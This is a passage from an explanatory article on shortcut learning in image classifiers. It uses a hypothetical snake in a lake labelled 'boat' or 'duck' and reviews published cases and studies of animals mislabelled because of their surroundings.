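# Shortcut learning in vision models: when a snake in water is labelled a boat or a duck

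## How a photo of a snake can be labelled "boat"

An image classifier is a model that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Classifiers sometimes label an animal as something else that usually appears in the same surroundings. Shown a snake swimming across a lake, a classifier might return "boat", with "duck" close behind. Researchers count many such errors as shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule during training that works on photographs like its training examples but fails on others. But the classifier might also return "boat" because the snake's long, thin body looks somewhat like a canoe, because the list lacks the right name for this snake, or because there is a real boat at the edge of the frame. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how a classifier chooses a label for a picture.

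### From photograph to label

An image classifier learns its rules from photographs that engineers have collected, each with the correct label attached. The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network guesses a label for each photograph, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct label scores higher next time and the others score lower. Many studies of these errors use ImageNet, whose classification contest has 1,000 categories and more than a million images. Each image has a single label because labelling every object would have cost too much, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

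The network's earlier layers turn pixels into features, which are numbers that rise when the picture contains a certain pattern. The pattern might be scales, feathers or ripples, though real features are often harder to name. The final layer gives each label a raw score, called a logit, by multiplying each feature by a weight specific to that label and adding up the products. The same feature can therefore raise one label's score and lower another's. For example, a feature for ripples may have a positive weight for "boat" and a negative weight for "snake". *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) ranks features by their importance to a label, defined as the feature's weight for that label multiplied by its average strength over the images that get that label.

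A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of label i, pᵢ is its probability, and n is the number of labels. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the gaps between logits matter. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable.

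Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, some label always ranks highest. Standard classifiers have no label for "background" or "none of these", so even empty parts of a picture are assigned to one of the listed categories, as Karjauv (2026) points out in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*. ImageNet's official list, *browse synsets*, has no plain "snake", "boat" or "duck". It has 17 kinds of snake, including "water snake" and "sea snake". Ducks appear as "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", and boats as "canoe", "speedboat", "gondola" and several more. The list also includes "lakeside" and "seashore". A swimming snake of any other kind has no correct label on this list, and a classifier that returned "lakeside" for it would be naming something the photograph does show.

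### The snake in numbers

A toy classifier has only three labels, "snake", "duck" and "boat". Each logit is the sum of the evidence from the object (the snake) and the evidence from the context (the background and any other objects). All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Label | Object evidence | Water adds | Logit in water | Probability in water | Grass adds | Logit on grass | Probability on grass |
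|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 16% | +1.0 | 3.0 | 92% |
| duck | 0.5 | +1.8 | 2.3 | 36% | 0 | 0.5 | 8% |
| boat | 0.2 | +2.4 | 2.6 | 48% | −2.0 | −1.8 | 1% |

(Rounding makes the grass probabilities add up to 101%.)

The snake's body provides the same evidence in both photographs, and on its own would give "snake" a probability of 72%. The body favours "snake" over "boat" by 1.8, but the water favours "boat" over "snake" by 2.9. This leaves "boat" 1.1 ahead, which makes it about three times as probable. On grass, the context adds 3.0 to the snake's lead, and the probability of "boat" falls almost to zero. The error on the lake depends on the weak evidence from the body as well as the weight on water. If the snake had been nearer or sharper, so that its body contributed more than 3.1 to its logit, the model would have chosen "snake" there too.

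Real networks do not keep separate accounts for object and context. In many of them, all the same, the final score has close to this form. The last layers of a typical network lay a coarse grid over the picture, often 7 by 7 cells, and hold a set of features for each cell. The network averages those features over the whole grid, a step called global average pooling, and computes the logits from the average. Where that last computation is linear, as Karjauv shows, the result equals the average of the logits that each cell would get by itself:

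image logit = (logit of cell 1 + logit of cell 2 + … + logit of cell N) / N

One can therefore add up the snake's cells and the water's cells separately, which shows that weak evidence over a large area can outweigh strong evidence in a small one. If the toy snake covers 5 of 49 cells, each of those cells needs a "snake" score of 19.6 to contribute 2.0 to the average. The 44 cells of water need a "boat" score of only about 2.7 each to contribute 2.4.

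Karjauv found signs of this dilution in ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Five networks named the object correctly in only 4% to 23% of the pictures, yet the correct label ranked first in at least one grid cell in 31% to 57% of them. Only one of the 49 cells had to be right, which could happen by luck, so the figures suggest that evidence is lost but don't reliably measure how much.

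Information also leaks between cells, so the split into snake cells and water cells is less clean than the formula implies. Karjauv studied two networks that use self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image exchange information. In about 90% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, at least one background cell ranked the object's label highest. Covering the object reduced the rate to between 36% and 38%, which shows that much of the information in those background cells had come from the object.

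### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A standard benchmark draws its test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, so it cannot expose a rule that relies on a pattern peculiar to that source. In their demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the answer. Either position or shape was enough to solve the training task, and some of the same researchers write in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*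 that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

Singla and Feizi distinguish core features from spurious ones. A core feature is a visual property that always belongs to the object, such as a snake's scales or head. A spurious feature is likely to occur with the object but isn't part of it, such as the water around a boat. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar distinction between "intended" and "shortcut" features, but they base it on how a feature performs on new data. Spurious features affect ordinary labels too. In one standard network, Singla and Feizi found that adding noise to the spurious regions of "drake" photographs cut accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to the core regions cut it by less than 5%.

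Water is a spurious feature of boats whether or not any model uses it. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) say that a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on a spurious feature instead of the relevant ones. They add that how strongly a feature is linked to a label does not affect whether it is spurious. Water would still be spurious if every training photograph of open water showed a boat, because water is not part of a boat.

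Some shortcuts rely on the object itself rather than its surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Skin is part of the animal, so texture is a core feature under Singla and Feizi's definition, but a rule that uses texture and ignores shape can still be a shortcut. Similarly, a model could label a snake "boat" because its wet, glossy back resembles a varnished hull, without using the lake at all.

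### Three different outcomes

A model can label a photo of a swimming snake "boat" because it relies on the scene and names an object that is common in such scenes but absent from the photo. Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar error, in which a network captioned an empty green hillside as grazing sheep.

A missing-context failure occurs when a model fails to name an object whose usual surroundings are absent, whatever label it gives instead. The standard example, also used by Geirhos and colleagues, is a cow on a beach. This can also happen with boats. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), an older type of classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while a neural network still found evidence for "boat" in the wreck's outline.

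One photograph can involve both mechanisms. The toy snake loses 0.5 for being away from land, and "boat" gains 2.4 from the lake. Even with that loss, "snake" would still have won with 61% if "duck" and "boat" had received no bonus. The error occurs because the water raises the scores of other labels, which an accuracy figure for "snake" would not reveal.

With a second-object label, the model names something else that is in the picture. If the snake swims past a moored canoe and the classifier returns "canoe", a benchmark whose only label for the image is "snake" marks the answer wrong. The organisers of the ImageNet contest foresaw this problem, using the example of a photograph containing a strawberry and an apple, and allowed each entrant five guesses per image. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes many ImageNet images as having several equally prominent objects. In its survey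 of earlier annotation work, *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) puts the share of images with more than one valid label at roughly 20%, from a sample of 20,000 in the validation set, the part of ImageNet that researchers keep back for testing.

Photos that contain several objects can make classifiers look worse than they are. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), models scored lower on these photos than on photos with one object, but the difference practically disappeared when the researchers accepted the name of any object present. A model that names an object other than the labelled one is therefore not necessarily using a shortcut, though it may be, since a model that outputs "canoe" for any calm water will sometimes be right by accident.

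### When the surroundings are good evidence

Using context is often correct. Suppose that of 1,000 training photographs of open water, 900 show a boat, 80 a duck and 20 a snake (invented numbers again). For a dark speck far out on a lake, "boat" is the best available guess, and 90% is the right confidence. Training rewards this answer. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Dive into Deep Learning explains that its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones for an ambiguous picture. A network that ignored the lake would score worse on such photographs. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also respond faster to objects in their expected surroundings, though missing surroundings affect their answers far less than a network's.

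A clear view of the animal should change the label. On open water, the odds of boat to snake are 900 to 20, or 45 to 1, before considering the object itself. Suppose the photo shows scales and a head of a kind that appears 1,000 times as often in photos of snakes as in photos of boats. The odds become 45 to 1,000, or about 22 to 1 in favour of the snake. A classifier can therefore give the water its proper weight and still label this photo correctly. The toy classifier fails because the snake's body shifts the odds only sixfold towards snake (e^1.8), while the water shifts them eighteenfold towards boat (e^2.9). That may be reasonable if the snake is a blur, but if it is clearly visible, the model has put too little weight on the animal or too much on the water.

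Context can also mislead a model when the link between scene and label changes. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish links that exist in the world from links created by data collection. Boats do float on water, and a model that relies on this will do well until it is given a photo of a boat on a trailer or a snake in a lake. A dataset with no swimming snakes adds another link, because a model trained on it learns that water rules out snakes. Such links can be strong. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) reviews earlier work in which classifiers given only patches consisting mostly of background beat chance on six of eight agricultural datasets.

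Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the task. A model that sorts photographs by habitat should use the lake and ignore the animal. Even among ImageNet's animal classes, a lake is good evidence for "water snake" over "sidewinder", a desert rattlesnake.

### Telling water apart from other causes

One photograph labelled "boat" is very weak evidence that the water caused the label. The basic test is to show the model the same snake, at the same size and angle, on a lake and on grass. If the label changes with the surroundings, the animal alone cannot explain it. Testing the background without the animal also helps. *Noise or Signal* (2020) identified images whose foreground alone got the correct label, while the full image and the background alone both got the same wrong one. About 3% of the predictions of a model trained on unaltered images fit this pattern. The toy classifier fits it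 too, with 72% "snake" for the body alone, 48% "boat" for the whole photograph and 62% "boat" for the empty lake. The test of the body alone is easy to forget, but it matters because a model that cannot recognise the snake on its own has a different problem.

The rival explanations need their own comparisons. If the long thin outline causes the error, the model should still answer "boat" when the snake is moved to grass, and should stop when a turtle replaces the snake in the lake. The tester also has to check that the list contains a correct name for this snake and that there is no canoe in the photograph. Swapping lake for lawn both removes the water and adds grass. In the toy example, grass makes "snake" more likely and "boat" less likely, so a switch from one label to the other overstates the effect of the water. Gravel or bare sand gives a fairer comparison, provided it has no strong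 associations. Geirhos and colleagues also ask that such a test differ clearly from the training data and still have a well-defined right answer, which excludes images too distorted for any label to be correct.

Editing a picture can itself change how a network labels it. Karjauv took a photograph of a garden spider in its web and covered the spider with a plain patch. The network's label for several cells of the surrounding web switched from "spider web" to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web behind it, and the network correctly labelled those cells "spider web". When the same patch was placed over the same spot, some of them switched to "garden spider" again. Changing the colour of the patch made no difference. This was a single photograph, and the cause remains open, but the web alone cannot have produced the switch. A test that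 pastes an object into a new scene therefore needs a control with the same edit but the original scene, such as the snake cut out and pasted back onto its own lake.

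## Reported cases of animals mislabelled by their surroundings

There appears to be no published case of a classifier labelling a swimming snake "boat" or "duck", so the snake is a hypothetical example. Researchers have reported similar errors with other animals, and in a few cases they changed the picture to see whether the label changed too.

### Sheep in empty fields

Microsoft's Azure cloud service included a tool that captioned and tagged photographs. In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, the optics researcher Janelle Shane (2018) reported that it tagged sheep in photographs of empty green hillsides. She zoomed in on one picture and found no sheep. When she took another photograph, sheep were nearby but outside the frame. She got the same result with every landscape of this type she tried, though she doesn't say how many.

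The picture contained no animal, so the error cannot have come from misreading a sheep's shape or coat. A forced choice between labels doesn't explain it either, because a tagging tool can leave a tag out. The tool might still have mistaken pale rocks for distant sheep. Changing the grass to sand while keeping the rocks would have tested that, but Shane reports no edited pictures.

Image-labelling programs also mislabelled sheep in unusual places. They labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep on a leash or in someone's arms as dogs, and sheep in water sometimes as birds or polar bears. Shane collected many such errors in a Twitter thread, mostly using NeuralTalk2, a different program from Azure, so the errors don't show any one system's behaviour. She doesn't count the sheep that the programs labelled correctly.

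The sheep in water labelled a polar bear is the closest of these cases to the snake in the lake. Both its pale, furry coat and the water could have led to the label, since polar bears swim. Shane also mentions sheep painted orange that were labelled flowers, so an animal's appearance can apparently produce an absurd label even when the scene contributes little. Goats in trees were labelled birds or possibly giraffes. Shane repeats a rumour that Azure's training data contained too many giraffes, and if it did, the tree may have had little to do with the giraffe label.

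*The Elephant in the Room* (2018) comes closer to a controlled test. It used an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. The researchers cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions into a photograph of a living room. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it returned "chair". Only the elephant's position changed, so the different results must depend on it. The detector may have returned "chair" because the label suits a living room, but also because the elephant covered part of the furniture or stood where a chair would normally stand. Pasting in the elephant also made the detector rename or miss some objects that the elephant did not touch.

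### The swimming alligator

ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs that Karjauv used, contains a swimming American alligator. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that the label varied erratically "with different frames", and that classifiers labelled other images of the swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". "Different frames" could mean slightly different framings of one picture, as Gizmodo reported, but it could equally mean separate shots of the same scene, in which the animal's pose, the light and the ripples would all differ a little. The case therefore can't show what cropping alone does.

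The wrong labels, "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", also make water an unlikely cause. Cliffs sometimes stand beside water, but lynxes and fox squirrels rarely swim. Hendrycks and colleagues list "drake", "canoe", "pelican" and "submarine" among the same 200 categories as the alligator, so a network that relied on the water had more suitable labels available. The alligator's rough back may have looked like rock or fur, though that is a guess.

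ImageNet-A cannot show how often such errors happen, because Hendrycks and colleagues selected pictures that networks got wrong. They downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist, where users upload and label wildlife photographs, and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. They cut each picture into ten overlapping crops and discarded it if a network classified any crop correctly, or if either network assigned more than 15% confidence to the correct label. They then kept at most 15 pictures for each pair of correct and wrong labels, and chose clear photographs from those by hand.

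For the dragonfly pictures in ImageNet-A, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers selected 80 of these. The 11% that survived the first step is not an error rate, because that step also removed pictures that a network got partly right, and some of the users' labels may be wrong. The researchers chose the 200 categories so that any confusion between them would look egregious, such as a Persian cat labelled "candle". An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with roughly 90% of the usual ImageNet pictures in the same categories.

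After viewing tens of thousands of candidate pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues listed several associations similar to the one in Shane's sheep example. Classifiers linked hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys, and snow with shovels. These are the researchers' impressions from pictures that the networks had already got wrong, but the paired things do often appear together.

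Surroundings can also mislead a network by looking like something else. Gizmodo describes a network that labelled a dragonfly "banana", and the researchers guessed that a yellow shovel nearby was the cause. Bananas don't usually appear with dragonflies or shovels, so the shovel's colour is the likelier cause. When Hendrycks and colleagues changed the colours of one picture that a network had confidently labelled "banana", the network labelled it correctly.

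### The shark labelled "killer whale"

ResNet-50 labelled an ImageNet photograph of a great white shark "killer whale". The photograph also shows a seal, a boat and a person. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to demonstrate a method for tracing an error to particular parts of a network, and then to particular parts of the picture.

Their method works on the network's filters, which are small groups of weights that each respond to a certain pattern. For a given picture, they measure how strongly the network's error would react to a tiny change in each weight, and average the result over the filter. They then compare this average with the filter's usual value:

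standardised score = (average for this picture − mean over all validation pictures) / standard deviation over all validation pictures

A filter with a high score is unusually important to this particular mistake. A second calculation finds the pixels that most affect the ten highest filter scores. In the shark picture, it highlighted the seal and the boat.

Levin and colleagues then covered different parts of the photograph and ran the network again.

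| Part covered | Result |
|---|---|
| Seal | "killer whale" became less probable but still ranked first |
| Most strongly highlighted areas | "great white shark" ranked first |
| Weakly highlighted areas as well | "great white shark" became more probable still |
| Person | "killer whale" became more probable than in the original |
| An area of water | "killer whale" became more probable than in the original |

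The seal might have looked like a killer whale to the network, but covering it alone did not correct the label. The water does not seem to have caused the error either, since covering part of it made the error worse. This is reasonable because sharks and killer whales both usually appear in the sea. Levin and colleagues suggest that the network may have linked "killer whale" to the combination of a sea creature and a man-made structure, and they found that ImageNet's pictures of killer whales often include structures similar to the boat. They do not describe a test with only the boat covered, which would have shown whether the seal still mattered without the boat.

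The masking results are less independent of the method than they look. The method uses the correct label to find pixels connected with the error, so covering those pixels should reduce the error. As a separate check, the researchers pasted the seal and the boat onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks that the network had labelled correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

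Levin and colleagues do not say whether the 3.75% rise is in percentage points. If "killer whale" started at 2%, a rise of 3.75 percentage points would take it to 5.75%, while a relative rise of 3.75% would take it to only 2.08%. They probably mean percentage points, because researchers commonly report changes in probability that way. But a rise of a few points would rarely be enough for a wrong label to overtake the correct one, and Levin and colleagues do not report that any of the 40 labels changed.

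The same average can also come from very different results. The changes across the 40 pictures add up to 150 percentage points. If three pictures rose by 40 points each, the average change for the other 37 would be less than one point.

A small rise in probability can still come from a fairly large change in the network's scores. Raising "killer whale" from 1% to 4.75% takes a gain of about 1.6 in logit relative to all the other labels together, compared with about 0.15 to raise it from 40% to 43.75%. If the network confidently labelled most of the 40 pictures "great white shark", the pasted objects may have provided a good deal of evidence without changing the answer.

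The direction of the change was remarkably consistent. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the probability of at least 39 rises in 40 would be less than one in 20 billion. But the researchers report no control in which they pasted something unrelated to killer whales, and almost any pasted object might have raised the probability of "killer whale". Suppose that a picture gets 90% for "great white shark", 2% for "killer whale" and 8% for everything else (invented numbers). A pasted object that hides part of the shark, or otherwise lowers its score, might reduce the shark's logit by 1.3 and leave the other logits unchanged. After softmax, "great white shark" would fall to 71% and "killer whale" would rise by 3.8 points to 5.8%, without any link between seals, boats and killer whales. Pasting a beach ball and a garden shed of the same sizes onto the same spots would show how much of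 the effect came specifically from the seal and the boat.

In a larger experiment that included a control, Levin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training pictures and collected its errors on the other half. In each picture the model got wrong, they covered the most strongly highlighted pixels outside the labelled object. On average, the correct label became more probable and the wrong one less probable, and both changes were statistically significant. Covering the same number of random pixels outside the object had no significant effect. This suggests that things outside the object contribute to many errors, though scattered random pixels are a weak control because the highlighted pixels may together cover a whole object, such as a boat.

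*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) tested a classifier on artificial photographs generated from written captions. One error it lists is sea lions being labelled "killer whale" when the caption described them jumping out of the water. The animal's pose, the splash, or both could have caused the error.

### A classifier built to fail, and a legend about tanks

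The best-known example of a classifier relying on the background is probably one that labelled a husky "wolf" because the dog was standing on snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained it badly on purpose by picking 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. They gave the classifier features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. Early layers mostly respond to edges and simple textures, so the classifier probably had little information about the shape of a wolf's head. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

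Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students then saw the same pictures with explanations that marked the image regions that led to each prediction.

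| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, fewer than half of these students mentioned the snow, even though it could explain both errors, and those who did also suggested other patterns. People are therefore likely to miss the cause of an error when they see only a few pictures. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces a snow detector, since ordinary training sets are much larger and rarely separate two animals so neatly by background.

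Some retellings leave out that the researchers did this deliberately. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 article that presents the wolf classifier as a network that learned the wrong thing by accident. The essay is mainly about an older story, in which the US Army trains a network to find tanks in photographs and later discovers that it has learned to recognise the weather.

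The details of the tank story change from one telling to the next. The network is supposed to tell American tanks from Russian ones, tanks from empty forest, or real tanks from plywood copies, but it actually detects clouds, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how the film was developed. Branwen traced versions back to 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s, but found no original report of the failure. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early neural network research. Fredkin was only speculating, and Branwen concludes that the researchers had built their dataset in a way that avoided the problem. Branwen accepts that networks do learn such accidental patterns but recommends using documented examples instead.

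### Other explanations for the snake

If a classifier labelled a photograph of a swimming snake "duck" or "canoe", the water would be an obvious possible cause, but several other explanations would also fit.

Some snakes swim with their head and neck above the surface, which can look like a duck from a distance. A long, low body followed by a wake can look like a canoe. The outline matters to at least some networks, such as the one in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that still found a boat in the shipwreck on land, though the older classifier in the same study relied on water. The wake is harder to classify as animal or surroundings, because the snake produces it but it isn't part of the snake. Four of five Salient ImageNet annotators said that one feature a network used for "canoe" focused on the water around the boat, and one of the four specifically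 mentioned the wake. Smoothing out the wake while leaving the rest of the lake unchanged would separate the effect of the wake from that of the water.

Water can also favour a snake label. In Salient ImageNet's notes on a feature for "water snake", four of the five annotators again pointed to the water or the background, and only one mentioned the snake's head. A lake may therefore raise the scores of both the ImageNet classes "canoe" and "water snake", and the label depends on which gains more.

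The classifier may have no label for the species. The groups of similar labels in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) include sea snakes, boa constrictors and rock pythons, but no anaconda, although anacondas spend much of their time in water. A missing species would explain the label "boa constrictor" better than "canoe", since the classifier has many other snake labels to choose from. But the probability can be split among those labels. If a network gives each of the 17 snake labels 4% and "canoe" 20%, "canoe" ranks first even though the snake labels total 68%. The tester can check for this without a new picture by adding up the probabilities of all the snake labels.

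Even a species on the list may have poor training pictures. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 12.3% of ImageNet's wildlife images are in the wrong category, including 82% of those under "night snake" and 70% of those under "green snake". A network trained on these pictures might give a real night snake a low "night snake" score in any surroundings, so "canoe" could rank above it without scoring high.

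A boat may also be in the picture, perhaps cut off at the edge or too small to notice at first. Or the classifier may overuse the label "boat" in general, as Azure reportedly overused "giraffe". The following comparisons would help separate these causes.

| Possible cause | Comparison picture | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Water | The same snake on gravel, and the same lake without the snake | The wrong label disappears on gravel and remains for the empty lake |
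| Raised head | A snake of the same species with its head lowered, at the same place in the lake | "Duck" disappears |
| Long body | A floating branch of the same length, without a wake | "Canoe" remains |
| Wake | The same snake and lake with the wake smoothed out | "Canoe" disappears |
| Missing species | A similar snake of a listed species, in the same position | The correct species ranks first |
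| Real boat | The same photograph with only the boat removed | "Boat" disappears |
| General preference for "boat" | Photographs of unrelated scenes on land | "Boat" is a common error there too |

These pictures work best in combination, because two causes may each be too weak to produce the error alone. In the earlier toy example, "duck" led "snake" by 0.8 on the lake. Water accounted for 2.3 of the difference between them, so without it "snake" would have led by 1.5. Suppose that the toy snake had its head raised, that lowering it would cost "duck" another 1.2, and that gravel favours neither label (these numbers are invented too). Ignoring "boat", the four possible pictures give these leads for "duck" over "snake":

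| | Head raised | Head lowered |
|---|---|---|
| On the lake | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| On gravel | −1.5 | −2.7 |

The model labels the snake "duck" only when it is on the lake with its head raised. Lowering the head or moving the snake to gravel removes the error, so a tester who tried only one of these changes might blame the posture alone or the water alone. Comparing the scores in all four pictures shows that both contribute, and that the water contributes about twice as much as the posture.

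It would be hard to photograph one snake in all these ways, but an image generator can produce many versions of each scene. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, a classifier labelled 0.0032% of generated robins "hummingbird" when the caption described just a robin, and 7.35% when it described a flying robin. A flying robin spreads its wings and also tends to have sky behind it, so, as with the snake's raised head in the lake, the comparison doesn't show whether the pose or the background caused the errors. Generating flying robins in front of a hedge and perched robins against the sky would separate the two, provided that someone checks that the images match their captions.

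## How often surroundings mislead models in natural photographs

Single cases can show that an object's surroundings affected its label, but not how often this happens. Counts of such errors in unedited photographs range from about one picture in 400 to every picture in a group. Much of this difference comes from how researchers chose the photographs. Ordinary photographs rarely show animals in odd places, so they produce few such errors. Sets such as ImageNet-A have a high error rate by design, because they consist of photographs that some network has already mislabelled.

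### ImageNet mistakes sorted by hand

ImageNet's validation set is the closest here to an ordinary sample, since nobody picked its pictures for being difficult. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, five researchers inspected every mistake that ViT-3B, an accurate classifier, made on about 20,000 of these pictures. They accepted any label that earlier annotators had judged valid, which left 676 apparent mistakes. Checking some of these took research. In one case, they identified the city from a bridge in the background, then used an image search to confirm that a plain yellow car was a taxi, as the classifier's label implied.

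In 298 of the 676 pictures, the classifier was right, the official label was faulty, or the answer was unclear. The researchers sorted the 378 clear errors that remained into four kinds, and later did the same for a second classifier, Greedy Soups.

| Kind of error | Example | ViT-3B (378 errors) | Greedy Soups (249 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar class | A wall clock labelled "sundial" | 64.0% | 69.1% |
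| Similar class, because the object is not on ImageNet's list | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Spurious correlation | A desk with a monitor and mouse, but no computer, labelled "desktop computer" | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Unusual example of the correct class | A puppy that doesn't yet look like its breed | 7.9% | 7.6% |

For ViT-3B, the 13.8% amounts to 52 pictures, or about one in 400 of those tested.

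Surroundings may not have caused all 52 errors. The researchers also used this category when the classifier seemed to be naming a real object in the picture but chose the label for something that looks nothing like it, and when the label made no sense in the scene, which suggests that the classifier gave the context too little weight. Surroundings may also have caused some errors in the other rows. If a classifier labels a rattlesnake beside a stream "water snake", the stream may be responsible, but under this method the error would count as a confusion between similar classes.

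The researchers judged each cause by eye, without changing anything in the picture. For several errors, they also searched the training data for an explanation. In one case, ViT-3B labelled a hammer "shovel". The ten most similar training pictures, as measured by the network's features, all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and the validation set contained no other hammer that stood upright or was outdoors. As with the swimming snake's raised head, posture and setting changed together, so the search suggests where the error came from but does not separate the effect of posture from that of setting.

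### ImageNet mistakes sorted by label pairs

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* separates animals from other things, which the hand-sorted figures don't. It used a program to sort the errors of 962 classifiers. To recognise spurious correlations, the program uses a list of things that tend to appear together. The researchers built this list from the new annotations in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, where one picture can have several labels. Leaving out the pictures they would test on, they found 6,622 with more than one label and collected every pair of labels that shared a picture. They then removed pairs of similar classes and pairs that occurred only once, which left 1,019.

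The program counts an error as spurious if the wrong label and one of the picture's correct labels form such a pair. For example, a classifier gave the label "ski" to a picture that shows a ski mask and a mountain but no ski.

For man-made objects, this rule marks up to 15% of the best classifiers' errors as spurious. For living things, which in ImageNet are almost all animals, the share is much smaller and stays roughly constant as classifiers improve. Across all classes, the rule marks 31 of ViT-3B's 378 errors as spurious, or about 8%. If ViT-3B follows the general pattern of a lower share for living things than for other classes, its share for living things must be below 8%.

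Surroundings may matter as much for animals as for other classes, despite causing a low share of the errors on animals. ImageNet divides animals very finely, with over 100 breeds of dog, and confusions between similar classes account for up to 88% of a classifier's errors on living things. These confusions reduce the share of every other kind of error, even if the number of errors caused by surroundings stays the same.

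The order in which the program checks for causes matters too. Suppose that a photograph shows a water snake on a lake and a classifier labels it "canoe". The program goes through these checks and stops at the first one that succeeds:

1. If there is a canoe in the picture, the label counts as correct.
2. If "canoe" and "water snake" belong to the same group of similar classes, the error is minor. They don't.
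3. If the picture seems to contain a boat that is missing from ImageNet's list, the error is also minor. To check this, the program uses CLIP, a kind of model trained to match images with captions, to find the ten most similar training pictures. If any of them has a boat label, CLIP picks the best name for the photograph from a list of candidates related to "canoe", and the check succeeds if that name isn't an ImageNet label.
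4. If the researchers behind *When does dough become a bagel?* had marked this picture as an unusual example of its class, that explains the error.
5. If "canoe" and a correct label form one of the 1,019 pairs, the error is spurious.
6. Otherwise, it is an unexplained "model failure".

The third check could easily go wrong here. The lake makes the photograph resemble pictures of boats, and "snake" is not among the candidate names, so the program might classify the picture as showing an unlisted type of boat. The water would then have misled the program much as it misled the classifier.

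If the photograph gets past that check, the result depends on its other labels. Snakes and canoes rarely share a picture, so the pair "water snake" and "canoe" is probably not on the list, and the error would remain unexplained. But if an annotator had also labelled the photograph "lakeside", the program would look for "lakeside" and "canoe", a pair much more likely to be on the list. The same error by the same classifier could therefore be classed as spurious or unexplained, depending on whether someone had labelled the shore. The same applies to "duck", with "drake" in place of "canoe".

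The program and the human reviewers often disagreed about ViT-3B. The program sorted the 52 errors that the reviewers had called spurious as follows:

| Program's category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Unexplained | 23 |
| Object not on the list | 12 |
| Similar class | 10 |
| Spurious correlation | 7 |

Only 7 of the program's 31 spurious errors were on the reviewers' list. Errors that both methods called spurious make up 2% of ViT-3B's mistakes, and errors that at least one called spurious make up 20%. The reviewers were not always right either. The program's developers reviewed all 85 errors that the two methods had explained differently and clearly preferred the reviewers' category for only 32. The similar totals, 14% by hand and 8% by program, therefore support each other less than they seem to.

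Both totals are also based on pictures from the same source as the training data. If ImageNet has few swimming snakes in its training set, it will have few in its validation set too, and a classifier that mislabelled all of them would lose little accuracy.

### The same species in two settings

A more direct approach is to collect photographs of one species in different surroundings and compare how often a model recognises it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, using a test set named CounterAnimal. They took photographs from iNaturalist, the wildlife site that also supplied pictures for ImageNet-A, and removed any in which the animal was mostly hidden or filled less than half of the picture. They then sorted each species' photographs by hand according to background, such as water, grass, snow or sky.

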